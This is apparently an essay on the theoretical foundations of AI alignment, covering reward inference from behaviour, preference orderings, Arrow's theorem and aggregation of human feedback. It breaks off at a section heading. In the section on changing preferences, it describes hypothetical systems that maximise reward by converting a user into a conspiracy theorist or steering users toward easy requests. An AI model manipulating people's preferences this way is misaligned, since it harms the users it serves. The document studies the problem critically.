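*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much of the reward function remains unknown when the observer's model of the person is exactly right. It does this for the three models that researchers use most, which are perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy. Maximal causal entropy assumes that a person seeks reward while keeping her behaviour as random as possible, which makes her avoid plans that one slip would ruin.

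Someone who always chooses her favourite option reveals less about her preferences than someone who sometimes chooses others. If a woman always takes cake when the canteen also has soup and salad, a helper learns only that she likes cake best, and won't know what to serve when it runs out. Suppose instead that she follows the Boltzmann formula, which makes her more likely to choose the options she prefers, and takes cake 75 per cent of the time, soup 20 per cent and salad 5 per cent. The helper can then infer that she prefers soup to salad. Skalse and Abate prove that under the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models, all the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour rank every policy in the same way, as long as they are used in the environment where she was observed.

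That condition is a serious restriction, because a main reason to learn a reward function is to use it in new environments. An observer who only wanted the same behaviour in the same environment could copy the behaviour directly.

Behaviour doesn't reveal two kinds of difference between reward functions. The first is a difference in how reward depends on chance when the average is the same. Suppose the bus is early half the time and late half the time, and cycling is worth 1.2 to the commuter. An early bus might be worth 2 and a late one 0, or the bus might be worth 1 either way. Its average value is 1 in both cases, so she cycles equally often. If a new timetable makes the bus early 90 per cent of the time, its average value rises to 1.8 in the first case but stays at 1 in the second, and an assistant that learned the wrong reward function will give bad advice.

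The second concerns time. Suppose the bus is worth 0.7 to her immediately, and cycling makes her feel good an hour later, which is worth 1. If she values a benefit an hour away at 90 per cent of an immediate one, cycling is worth 0.9 and she cycles. She would also cycle if she enjoyed the ride itself, worth 0.9 at once, and felt nothing afterwards. An assistant that values the later benefit at only 50 per cent will recommend the bus if it uses the first account (0.5 against 0.7) and cycling if it uses the second (0.9 against 0.7).

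Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the environment's probabilities, or almost any change in the discount factor, however small, two reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can be a distance of 1 apart. On their scale, 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 is the distance between exact opposites. To see how a small change can matter so much, suppose an early bus is worth 1,001 and a late one −999. If each is equally likely, the average is 1, but if the bus is early 51 per cent of the time, the average is 21.

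No reasonable observer would believe those numbers. The theorem shows that the observer has no guarantee when every possible reward function is allowed, including absurd ones. Assuming that nobody cares about punctuality a thousand times more than about the ride would rule out this example. This assumption is about what people value, and it doesn't require a theory of how they think.

### How mistakes in the model spread

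In practice, no model of a person is exactly right. Skalse and Abate find that how much a mistake matters depends on what the observer wants to recover. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model and wants only the best policy can get the exact probabilities wrong, as long as the person's most frequent action in every situation is the best one for her and she takes each of the others at least occasionally. To recover the whole ranking of policies, the observer can be wrong only about *β*. If the observer instead assumes perfect choice, that assumption must be exactly right in both cases.

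Mistakes about a person's patience, or about the probabilities she uses, are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about either, then for any limit below 0.5, the error in the inferred reward can exceed it for some possible person. At an error of 0.5, the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one. Small errors in the observed behaviour can also be serious. If someone takes cake 50.1 per cent of the time and the observer records 49.9, the inferred preference is reversed. This happens with people who are almost indifferent to everything, and Skalse and Abate accept that such people are probably rare.

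Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though their first result was also negative. They measured the error in a model of a person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the person's action and its probability in the model. If she drives 80 per cent of the time and the model's figure is 70, the divergence is about 0.026. They proved that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small divergence can produce an error in the inferred reward, measured by squared distance, that is more than half the largest possible.

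The proof uses a hypothetical person who differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. In one example, she may be a billion times as drawn to a tiny range of actions around the one the observer happened to see. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely, so they add a condition that excludes them, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/*c* times the divergence, where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds, so halving the error in the model halves this limit.

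Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation problems violate the condition. Their limits can also be loose. For a person who is less patient than the observer thinks, the divergence is at most 2*AM* × |*γ₁* − *γ₂*| / ((1 − *γ₁*)(1 − *γ₂*)), where *A* is the number of actions, *M* is the largest reward, and *γ₁* and *γ₂* are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit is 50. If the divergence were that large, the model's probabilities for her actions would typically be too low by a factor of *e*⁵⁰, so the observer learns almost nothing from the limit.

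Experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging than the formula. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad, and the observer had to infer the pad's position from their flying. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate all ten together, then changed the observer's model of the players in steps, from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved. The test was easy, however, because the observer had to infer only one number and was given everything else about the task.

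Skalse and Abate object that the numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of how much they disagree. Swapping rewards of 0.01 for cake and −0.01 for salad reverses the preference but barely changes the numbers, while multiplying rewards of 1 and −1 by 100 changes the numbers a lot but leaves the preference the same. They also object to Hong and colleagues' assumption that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

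That assumption largely explains why one group found that small errors about patience do limited harm, while the other found that they can do almost unlimited harm. An observer who already knows that the player wants to reach a pad, and only has to find it, has ruled out nearly all the strange reward functions on which the negative theorems depend. Assumptions about a person's goals can therefore make up for some ignorance of how she reasons.

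A badly wrong model of the person still leads to serious errors about what they want. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), compared observers who knew which bias a simulated person had with observers who always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong model made the inferred reward far less accurate than changing from one bias to another did. In one example, a short-sighted agent walked to a nearby reward because it could not see a better one further away. The Boltzmann observer concluded that the distant reward could not be much better. Some biases made the reward easier to infer if the observer knew about them.

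### Learning a person's biases from data

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways researchers have tried to improve their models of people. They can add known biases by hand or have a machine learn the biases from data. If the second approach worked, it would weaken the case for a formal theory, because nobody would have to write down how people think.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people moving around random 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. There were six kinds of person: a perfect planner, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, one who gave in to nearby temptations, and one who took detours to avoid them. Each kind also had a version that made random slips. A neural network used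 8,000 demonstrations to learn how the person planned. They then measured how much true reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

| How the observer models the person | Average reward collected, as a share of the maximum |
| --- | --- |
| Assumes perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5% |
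| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last two rows come close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem experimentally. Both models used the same data and network, but only one started with the assumption that people are roughly rational. The model without that assumption inferred almost worthless rewards, yet it predicted behaviour better. In new mazes, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the other model. Someone choosing between the models by their predictions would therefore have picked the one that was worse at inferring rewards.

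Learning the planner also reduced the reward recovered when the person planned perfectly. An exact calculation recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, but the network that learned from known rewards recovered only 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results favour learning more than that conclusion suggests. When the same person made random slips, the network recovered 91.4 per cent, while the exact calculation, which did not allow for slips, recovered 8.7 per cent. Exact calculation is therefore better only when its assumptions are roughly right.

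The people in this experiment were simulated, and Shah and colleagues assumed that each one had the same biases in every maze. They call this a strong assumption, since people may use different shortcuts for different tasks.

### Other environments, people's own words and the inside of the head

When one record of behaviour is ambiguous, watching the same person in several environments reduces the ambiguity if the observer knows her planner, a result Skalse and Abate credit to Cao and colleagues. The bus example shows why. Let *x* be the value of an early bus and *y* the value of a late one. If the commuter's behaviour reveals an average value of 1 under the old timetable and 1.8 under the new one, then 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 1 and 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 1.8. The only solution is *x* = 2 and *y* = 0.

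But if we don't know how she turns her preferences into choices, observing her in new environments may not help. Someone with the opposite preferences who always seeks the outcome they like least would behave the same, under every timetable, as someone with her preferences who always seeks the best one.

The assistant could also ask the commuter what she prefers. Suppose she drives four mornings in five but says she would rather cycle. Before she answers, the assistant thinks it equally likely that she prefers driving or that she prefers cycling but oversleeps. If it assumes that people report their preferences correctly 90 per cent of the time, the probability that she prefers cycling rises to 90 per cent. If it assumes 50 per cent, the probability doesn't change, and if it assumes 10 per cent, the probability falls to 10 per cent. Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so the theorem applies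 to it too, and the assistant still needs an assumption about how her preferences affect what she says.

That assumption may be easier to defend than one about every habit she has. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn against taking people's accounts of themselves at face value. They cite evidence that people overlook their own biases and that the order of questions changes what people say they value. Some participants also changed their minds when Slovic and Tversky argued with them about which answer to a puzzle on risk was rational. An assistant that relied on self-reports would need to know which of a person's conflicting answers to believe.

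A third possibility is to look at how the person reaches her decision. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has both of the remaining tens. She might call because she wants the money and has worked out that he probably lacks the tens. She might also make the same call because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and has guessed from his confidence that he has them. If she were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

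This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and neurons have no labels. To use a brain in this way, the observer would need a theory that connects its activity to beliefs and goals. Of the three extra sources of evidence, this one comes closest to requiring the kind of theory Soares wants, although it would be a theory of human minds rather than artificial ones.

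### How much of a model the observer needs

The inference claim is true in the weak form that we cannot infer a person's wishes from any amount of behavioural data without some assumption about how her wishes lead to her actions. This result is stronger than any of Williams's because its proof is short and its assumptions favour the observer.

The observer may not need a full theory of intelligence. Skalse and Abate give the best reason to think one is needed when they write that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science, psychology and artificial intelligence. But to find the commuter's best policy, the observer might only need to know that she usually does what is best for her and have a list of the exceptions, such as oversleeping. Shah and colleagues needed only a rough assumption of rationality, which the network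 then corrected from data.

People also infer one another's preferences every day without any formal theory, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that these judgements often agree. They conclude that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that people could not have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong later proposed ways to build such assumptions into a machine. Someone who thinks alignment requires a formal theory can reply that everyday guesses are too unreliable for a powerful system, and the results on misspecification partly support that reply. Nobody has shown how accurate the assumptions must be for real people with complicated goals.

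A better theory of thinking might not supply the missing assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can predict everything the person will do and still can't tell what she wants. Similarly, a perfect theory of the commuter's brain might predict every morning she will oversleep, but someone would still have to decide whether oversleeping is a failure to do what she wants or evidence that she wants to sleep. That decision is partly a judgement about which of her wishes should count.

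All these methods also assume that there is a single reward function to find. Skalse and Abate mention their earlier proof that no reward function can express certain natural kinds of preference. If the commuter's preferences are of that kind, even an observer with a perfect model of her reasoning could not find a reward function that expresses them.

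## Whether human values can be put in one ranking

The ordering claim says that alignment requires a ranking of a person's preferences, which an observer can recover only if the person has one. Psychologists have tested whether people's choices fit a ranking, mostly by looking for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. These would be a serious problem for the ordering claim because no utility function can represent them.

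### Tversky's gambles

A rule that sounds sensible can produce circular preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. When two candidates' scores differ by three points or less, she therefore hires the more experienced one. Suppose X has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Y has 122 and four years, and Z has 124 and two years. She prefers X to Y and Y to Z because of experience, but Z to X because of intelligence.

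Tversky designed five gambles to tempt people into the same pattern.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring gambles therefore looked almost equally likely to win, and Tversky expected some people to choose the one with the larger prize. The difference in chances between *a* and *e* was easy to see, so he expected the same people to choose *e*.

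Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a screening session, and the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose *a* over *b* 75 per cent of the time, *b* over *c* 85 per cent, *c* over *d* 80 per cent and *d* over *e* 85 per cent, but chose *a* over *e* only 15 per cent of the time. Tversky counted students as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. By that definition, six of the eight had circular preferences, and he found the result statistically significant for five of them. When he explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

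Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce circular choices reliably, not how common they are. The effect also depended on the gaps between the gambles' chances of winning. In a new group of 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with these gambles, but only six did when he doubled the gaps.

### A changing ranking can look circular

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to Tversky's definition because someone with a consistent ranking at every moment can still appear to have circular preferences. For example, a commuter's ranking might depend on the day.

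| Day | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Cycle | Bus | Drive |
| Wednesday | Bus | Drive | Cycle |
| Friday | Drive | Cycle | Bus |

A commuter offered two options at a time over many weeks might choose cycling over the bus, the bus over driving, and driving over cycling, each two-thirds of the time. Her preferences are circular by Tversky's definition, but they are not circular on any single day.

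Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore tested a different hypothesis, that each choice comes from some complete and transitive ranking, which may change from one choice to the next. Write *P(x, y)* for the probability that a person chooses *x* over *y*. The hypothesis implies that for any three options,

*P(x, y)* + *P(y, z)* − *P(x, z)* ≤ 1.

To see why, take a single ranking and score each statement 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, then add the first two scores and subtract the third. If the ranking puts *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, it must also put *x* above *z*, so the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Otherwise at most one of the first two statements is true, so the total is at most 1. An average over many rankings therefore cannot exceed 1 either. The commuter passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, but someone who always preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* would score 1 + 1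 − 0 = 2.

Tversky's student chose *a* over *c* 70 per cent of the time and *c* over *e* 60 per cent of the time, which gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. That is above the limit, but with only 20 choices per pair, an excess of this size can easily arise by chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together, only one of the eight students violated them significantly, and another was on the borderline. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices violated the inequalities significantly, both from the same student. A 5 per cent test would produce up to about 2.7 such violations by chance. The test was fairly sensitive, detecting 77 per cent of 1,000 simulated violations.

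These results do not prove that people's preferences are transitive. A student with one fixed circular preference who followed it only two-thirds of the time, and made mistakes the rest of the time, would also pass. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, also found that circular preferences can be the most common pattern for specially designed lotteries, even after considering transitive explanations that allow for noise.

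Their lotteries are based on a mathematical paradox. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7, with each prize equally likely. A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Anyone who prefers the lottery that is more likely to pay more will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, although all three pay $5 on average. Experimenters therefore seem able to provoke circular preferences, but there is little evidence that people's values are circular in general.

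There is much better evidence that people's rankings vary. A defender of the ordering claim can account for some of this variation by including the circumstances in the options, so that the commuter ranks "cycling on a Monday" separately from "cycling on a Friday". This works as long as someone knows which circumstances matter.

### Values without a common measure

Most of these experiments forced people to choose one of two options, so they could not reveal whether people are sometimes unable to compare the options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may not think either is better.

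Like the commuter who cannot compare cycling with driving, she need not be indifferent between staying and leaving. Philosophers argue for this with the small-improvement argument. Suppose someone offers her $1,000 to stay. Staying with the money is clearly better than staying without it, so if staying and leaving were equally good, staying with the money would be better than leaving, by transitivity. But she may find the choice just as hard as before. In that case, neither staying nor leaving is better and they are not equally good, so her ordering is incomplete.

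She may have a complete ranking without knowing what it is. Similarly, someone who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier still won't know after a friend slips a sheet of paper into one of them, even though both suitcases have definite weights. The argument does not rule this out, because it shows only that her preferences have a gap if she is right about what they are.

Some theorists instead accept that people have gaps in their preferences but argue that a rational agent would not, because others could exploit those gaps. Suppose she plans to stay and take the $1,000. Someone offers to let her move abroad instead, and she accepts because she does not think moving is worse. She is then offered the chance to stay without the $1,000, and she accepts for the same reason. She ends up staying, as she had planned, but without the $1,000.

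Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, reply that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap, and her preferences could stay incomplete. The remaining dispute is whether it is rational for a choice to depend on past offers as well as on what is still possible. People who think it is not can still accept the argument for completeness.

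Formal methods can represent the gap in any case. One way is to use a set of utility functions instead of one, and to say that she prefers *x* to *y* only if every function in the set gives *x* more utility. Suppose staying scores 10 for freedom and 2 for security, moving scores 2 and 10, and the $1,000 raises security by 0.1. She will not say exactly how much freedom counts, but gives it between 40 and 60 per cent of the total weight.

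| Option | Utility if freedom counts for 40% | Utility if freedom counts for 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 5.20 | 6.80 |
| Stay with $1,000 | 5.26 | 6.84 |
| Move | 6.80 | 5.20 |

Staying with the money is better than staying without it in both columns, but neither version of staying is better than moving in both. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, so incommensurable values rule out a single utility function but still allow a formal ordering.

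The drawback is that the ordering gives no guidance on choosing between options it leaves unranked. An assistant could use it to reject staying without the money, but would need some other rule for the remaining choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would help her make an informed decision and stay neutral about which option is best. If its designers had given it a complete ranking, it might have steered her towards one country before she had formed a preference.

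### Norms for a role instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is a broader criticism of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the preferentist approach, which they divide into four theses. The first is that people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. The second is that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard. The third is that a system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible, and the fourth is that it is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

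Incommensurable values count against the first thesis, and the reply about swaps counts against the second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise three further objections to expected utility as a standard of rationality. For many utility functions, working out the best action takes more computation than any realistic agent could manage. The standard also excludes very little behaviour, since even something that does nothing counts as maximising some utility function. And it gives no guidance on which preferences are acceptable, so even a cruel person can satisfy it.

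Their deeper objection is that preferences are not basic, because people form them from reasons and values. Suppose the commuter ranks cycling above the bus and the bus above driving, and a company then starts renting out electric scooters. If she cycles for her health, a scooter is a poor substitute, but if she cycles to save money, it might be a good one. Her assistant can't work out her reason from her ranking of the old options. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism, that alignment researchers rarely try to define values.

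A formalist can accept this and rank the reasons, for example by giving health and cost separate scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider that an improvement but doubt that it captures concepts like helpfulness. To judge whether an action was helpful, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier.

They propose aligning each system with the norms that suit its social role. An assistant would follow the standards of a good assistant, which include admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard choices to her, letting her values develop without manipulating them, and refusing to harm other people. They argue that developers already do something like this. When companies pay people to compare a language model's answers, they usually ask which answer follows the instructions better or does less harm, so the raters are judging answers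 against a standard rather than reporting what they would personally enjoy.

This seems to describe the practice accurately, but the practice still involves rankings. If a user asks for help with a kind lie, helpfulness and honesty conflict, and someone has to decide which takes priority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also support some formal methods. They recommend formal logics of obligation and permission, and they accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as planning a journey, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another.

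One of their own proposals depends on a formal ordering with deliberate gaps. Suppose an assistant earns 1 for each easy request it fulfils and 0.3 for each hard one. If it maximises the total, it has a reason to persuade the user to make easy requests. They suggest having the assistant rank all courses of action for any fixed series of requests, but giving it no preferences between different series. It would then try to do each task well without favouring some requests over others. They admit that nobody yet knows how to train systems to do this on a large scale.

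### Preferences that change, and that AI can change

A ranking of norms or outcomes also has to apply at a particular time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, so it can't satisfy both requests.

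They model such cases by extending the Markov decision process, the standard set-up of states, actions and a single reward function that Ng and Russell also used. Carroll and colleagues add a variable *θ*, the person's "cognitive state", which covers everything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions. Each value of *θ* has its own reward function *R_θ*. The probability of the next step is

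*T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)*,

so the system's action *a* can change both the world, from *s* to *s′*, and the person who evaluates it, from *θ* to *θ′*.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates being shown one at −100 in his natural state, but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, four of which show the problem.

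| Whose evaluation counts | What the system does |
| --- | --- |
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if there are more than two steps, because later rewards outweigh the first penalty |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if there is only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone if he starts in his natural state, but keeps him converted if he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
| Every state Bob could be in, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Does nothing |

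Using people's initial preferences can go wrong in another way, though it may look like the safest choice. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues found that each of the eight objectives either allowed influence that people might object to or was so cautious that the system could often do nothing. They think the usual training of language models on human ratings resembles the second row, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

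They also observe that people's judgement of an example can change when the story changes but the mathematics does not. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons for a child who hates them at first and later loves them, many people would approve of the influence, even though the numbers are the same. No formula that takes only those numbers as input can give the answer most people want in both cases, so someone has to add a judgement about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

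Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from three axioms about preferences: they have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values; they change; and people construct them through interaction, including with whoever is measuring them. They cite experiments by Kahneman and Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment when the researchers described its results as survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities were the same.

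Kanwal and Tran's formal model is a set of layered state variables inside a control system. As in Carroll and colleagues' model, the system's actions affect both the world and the person. Carroll and colleagues ask which of a person's evaluations should count, while Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how her preferences change over time. They want those changes to be coherent, based on good information, protected from manipulation, acceptable to her on reflection, and likely to leave her with more power over an uncertain future. A phone assistant that books a car every morning until a commuter loses the habit of cycling may satisfy all her requests and still fail this standard.

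The proposal still requires a ranking, but of paths, because designers who regulate preferences need to know which paths are better than others. Kanwal and Tran do not want systems to avoid all influence, since schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately. The difficult part is therefore distinguishing education from manipulation.

Formalists often reply that we should rank what people would want if they were fully informed and had thought carefully, which Li calls their ideal preferences. This deals well with framing, because people who notice that the two descriptions of the treatment mean the same thing have a reason to give the same answer to both. It also deals with some changes of mind, such as those caused by new facts. It doesn't help the man who would hate being a poet, because he could know everything about his future self and still have to decide whether his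 present or future preferences should count. In cases like his, there may be several equally good candidates for a person's ideal preferences.

### Rankings for several people

Different people's rankings conflict in much the same way as one person's rankings at different times. Suppose three housemates, Ana, Ben and Chloe, share an assistant that must choose one way for them to travel together. Ana has the commuter's Monday ranking, Ben her Wednesday ranking and Chloe her Friday ranking. Ana and Chloe prefer cycling to the bus, Ana and Ben prefer the bus to driving, and Ben and Chloe prefer driving to cycling. Majority voting therefore produces a circular ranking, even though each housemate's own ranking is complete and transitive.

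The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a rule that turns any combination of individual rankings into one complete and transitive shared ranking. We also want it to meet three conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, so does the shared ranking.
- Independence: how the shared ranking orders *x* and *y* depends only on how each person orders *x* and *y*.
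- No dictator: nobody's strict preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all three. The housemates' circle is the main step in one proof. A group is decisive if the shared ranking puts *x* above *y* whenever all the group's members do. By unanimity, everyone together is decisive. Take any decisive group of two or more people and split it in two. Suppose the first part ranks the options as Ana does, the second as Ben does, and everyone outside the group as Chloe does.

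Both parts prefer the bus to driving, so the shared ranking puts the bus above driving. It must also rank cycling against the bus. If it puts cycling at least level with the bus, then by transitivity it puts cycling above driving, which only the first part wants. If it puts the bus above cycling, only the second part wants that. Either way, the shared ranking follows one part's preference against everyone else's. By independence, it will do so whenever people disagree in the same way about those two options, and a further short argument extends this to every pair, so that part is decisive on its own. We can keep splitting until the decisive group has only one member, who is a dictator.

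The theorem uses only the order of people's preferences, so one way to avoid its conclusion is to also use how strong those preferences are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under this theorem, if each person and the AI satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, everyone shares the same beliefs, and the AI respects unanimous preferences, then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions. But Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights.

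Suppose Ana's utilities for cycling, the bus and driving are 10, 9 and 0, Ben's are 0, 10 and 5, and Chloe's are 2, 0 and 10. With equal weights the totals are 12, 19 and 15, so they take the bus. Doubling Chloe's utilities to 4, 0 and 20 leaves her preferences unchanged, but the totals become 14, 19 and 25, so they drive. To justify either result, someone has to compare how much each outcome matters to different people, and their separate preferences don't contain enough information to do that.

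Developers face this problem whenever they train a model on several people's ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that the usual method amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. The rule avoids circular rankings but gives up independence, so the order of two options can depend on a third. Suppose three raters rank answer A above B and B above C, while two rank B above C and C above A. If first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0, B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. Without C, A would win, because three of the five raters prefer it to B.

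Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, used the kinds of condition that Arrow used to judge methods of fitting a reward function to people's comparisons. They showed that when the reward has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features, the standard method and a broad family of similar ones can fail basic conditions, even unanimity.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose every rater values accuracy, but 40 per cent of them also like long answers and 60 per cent like short ones, and each cares five times as much about a line of length as about a point of accuracy. In the first comparison, one answer is a point less accurate than the other but 100 lines longer, and 40 per cent choose it. In the second, one answer is a point less accurate but a line shorter, and 60 per cent choose it. Let *t* be the reward for a point of accuracy and *s* the reward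 for a line of length. Under the Boltzmann formula, with *β* set to 1, the best fit satisfies

−*t* + 100*s* = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405 and −*t* − *s* = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

The solution is *t* = −0.397 and *s* = −0.008. A model trained on this reward would therefore prefer the less accurate of two equally long answers, although no rater does. Adding a unanimous comparison between two equally long answers that differ by 0.1 points of accuracy raises *t* only to about −0.19. Ge and colleagues designed a different rule that respects unanimity, so the problem comes from the method of combining the ratings, not from the idea of a shared reward function.

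LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the question "is this system aligned?" is incomplete unless one also asks for whom, to what degree, and by what standard. He bases his definition on the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf.

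Suppose the housemates' assistant adopts Ana's ranking, and we measure alignment by the share of pairs on which two rankings agree. The assistant is then fully aligned with Ana, but it agrees with Ben on only one pair in three, and likewise with Chloe. No ranking agrees with all the housemates on every pair. An assistant can still be more or less aligned with each of them, and people can argue about whether the division is fair.

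### Which objections an ordering can survive

Incommensurable values, changing preferences and disagreement between people all count against a single complete ranking. The formalist can answer all three by collecting the relevant rankings and preferring *x* to *y* only when *x* is higher in every one. For the migrant, the rankings come from different weights on freedom and security; for Bob, from the states he could be in; and for the housemates, from different people. The resulting order can't be circular if the separate rankings are transitive, and Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the order need not be complete.

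A shared order has the weakness that it may be almost empty. Ana, Ben and Chloe do not all agree on how to rank any pair of options, so their shared order contains nothing. If we add a fourth option that they all consider worse than the other three, such as walking along a motorway in a storm, the assistant can rule it out. A shared order is more useful for identifying options to avoid than for choosing one.

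Circular preferences would be a more serious objection, because no transitive ordering can represent them, even one that leaves some pairs unranked, but the evidence for them is the weakest. Framing effects come closer to ruling out any ordering taken directly from people's answers, since the same person can rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders on the same day, depending on how they are described. To keep an ordering, a formalist has to decide which of that person's answers to count, or replace them with ideal preferences.

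That decision is also the main limit on the unanimity rule. If the converted Bob has a vote, the system is never allowed to do anything he would oppose. If he has no vote, someone has excluded him for reasons that are not in any of the rankings. The same is true of a housemate with malicious preferences. Someone has to make these judgements before a formal ordering can record them.

None of this shows that alignment requires an ordering. Norms for a role can guide a system without ranking every outcome, and so can a verifier that only separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones. Someone could reply that "acceptable is better than unacceptable" is a formal ordering with two levels. That would defend the claim that alignment requires an ordering, but in a form so weak that most of its critics could accept it.

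## The argument that theory must come before building

Whether people's values take the form of a ranking or a set of norms, engineers still have to build a system that acts on them. The theory claim is that they cannot do this reliably until they have a theory of how such a system thinks. The usual argument for it has four steps:

1. At some point, an AI system will be able to do harm that nobody can undo.
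2. A system that powerful will think differently from weaker ones, or will have options they never had, so good behaviour in earlier tests does not show that it will behave well.
3. Its designers must therefore predict its behaviour from something other than its record.
4. Only a theory of how such minds work can supply the prediction.

Supporters of the conclusion disagree about how formal the theory must be, and one of them, Melanie Mitchell, reaches it by a different route.

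### The rocket analogy

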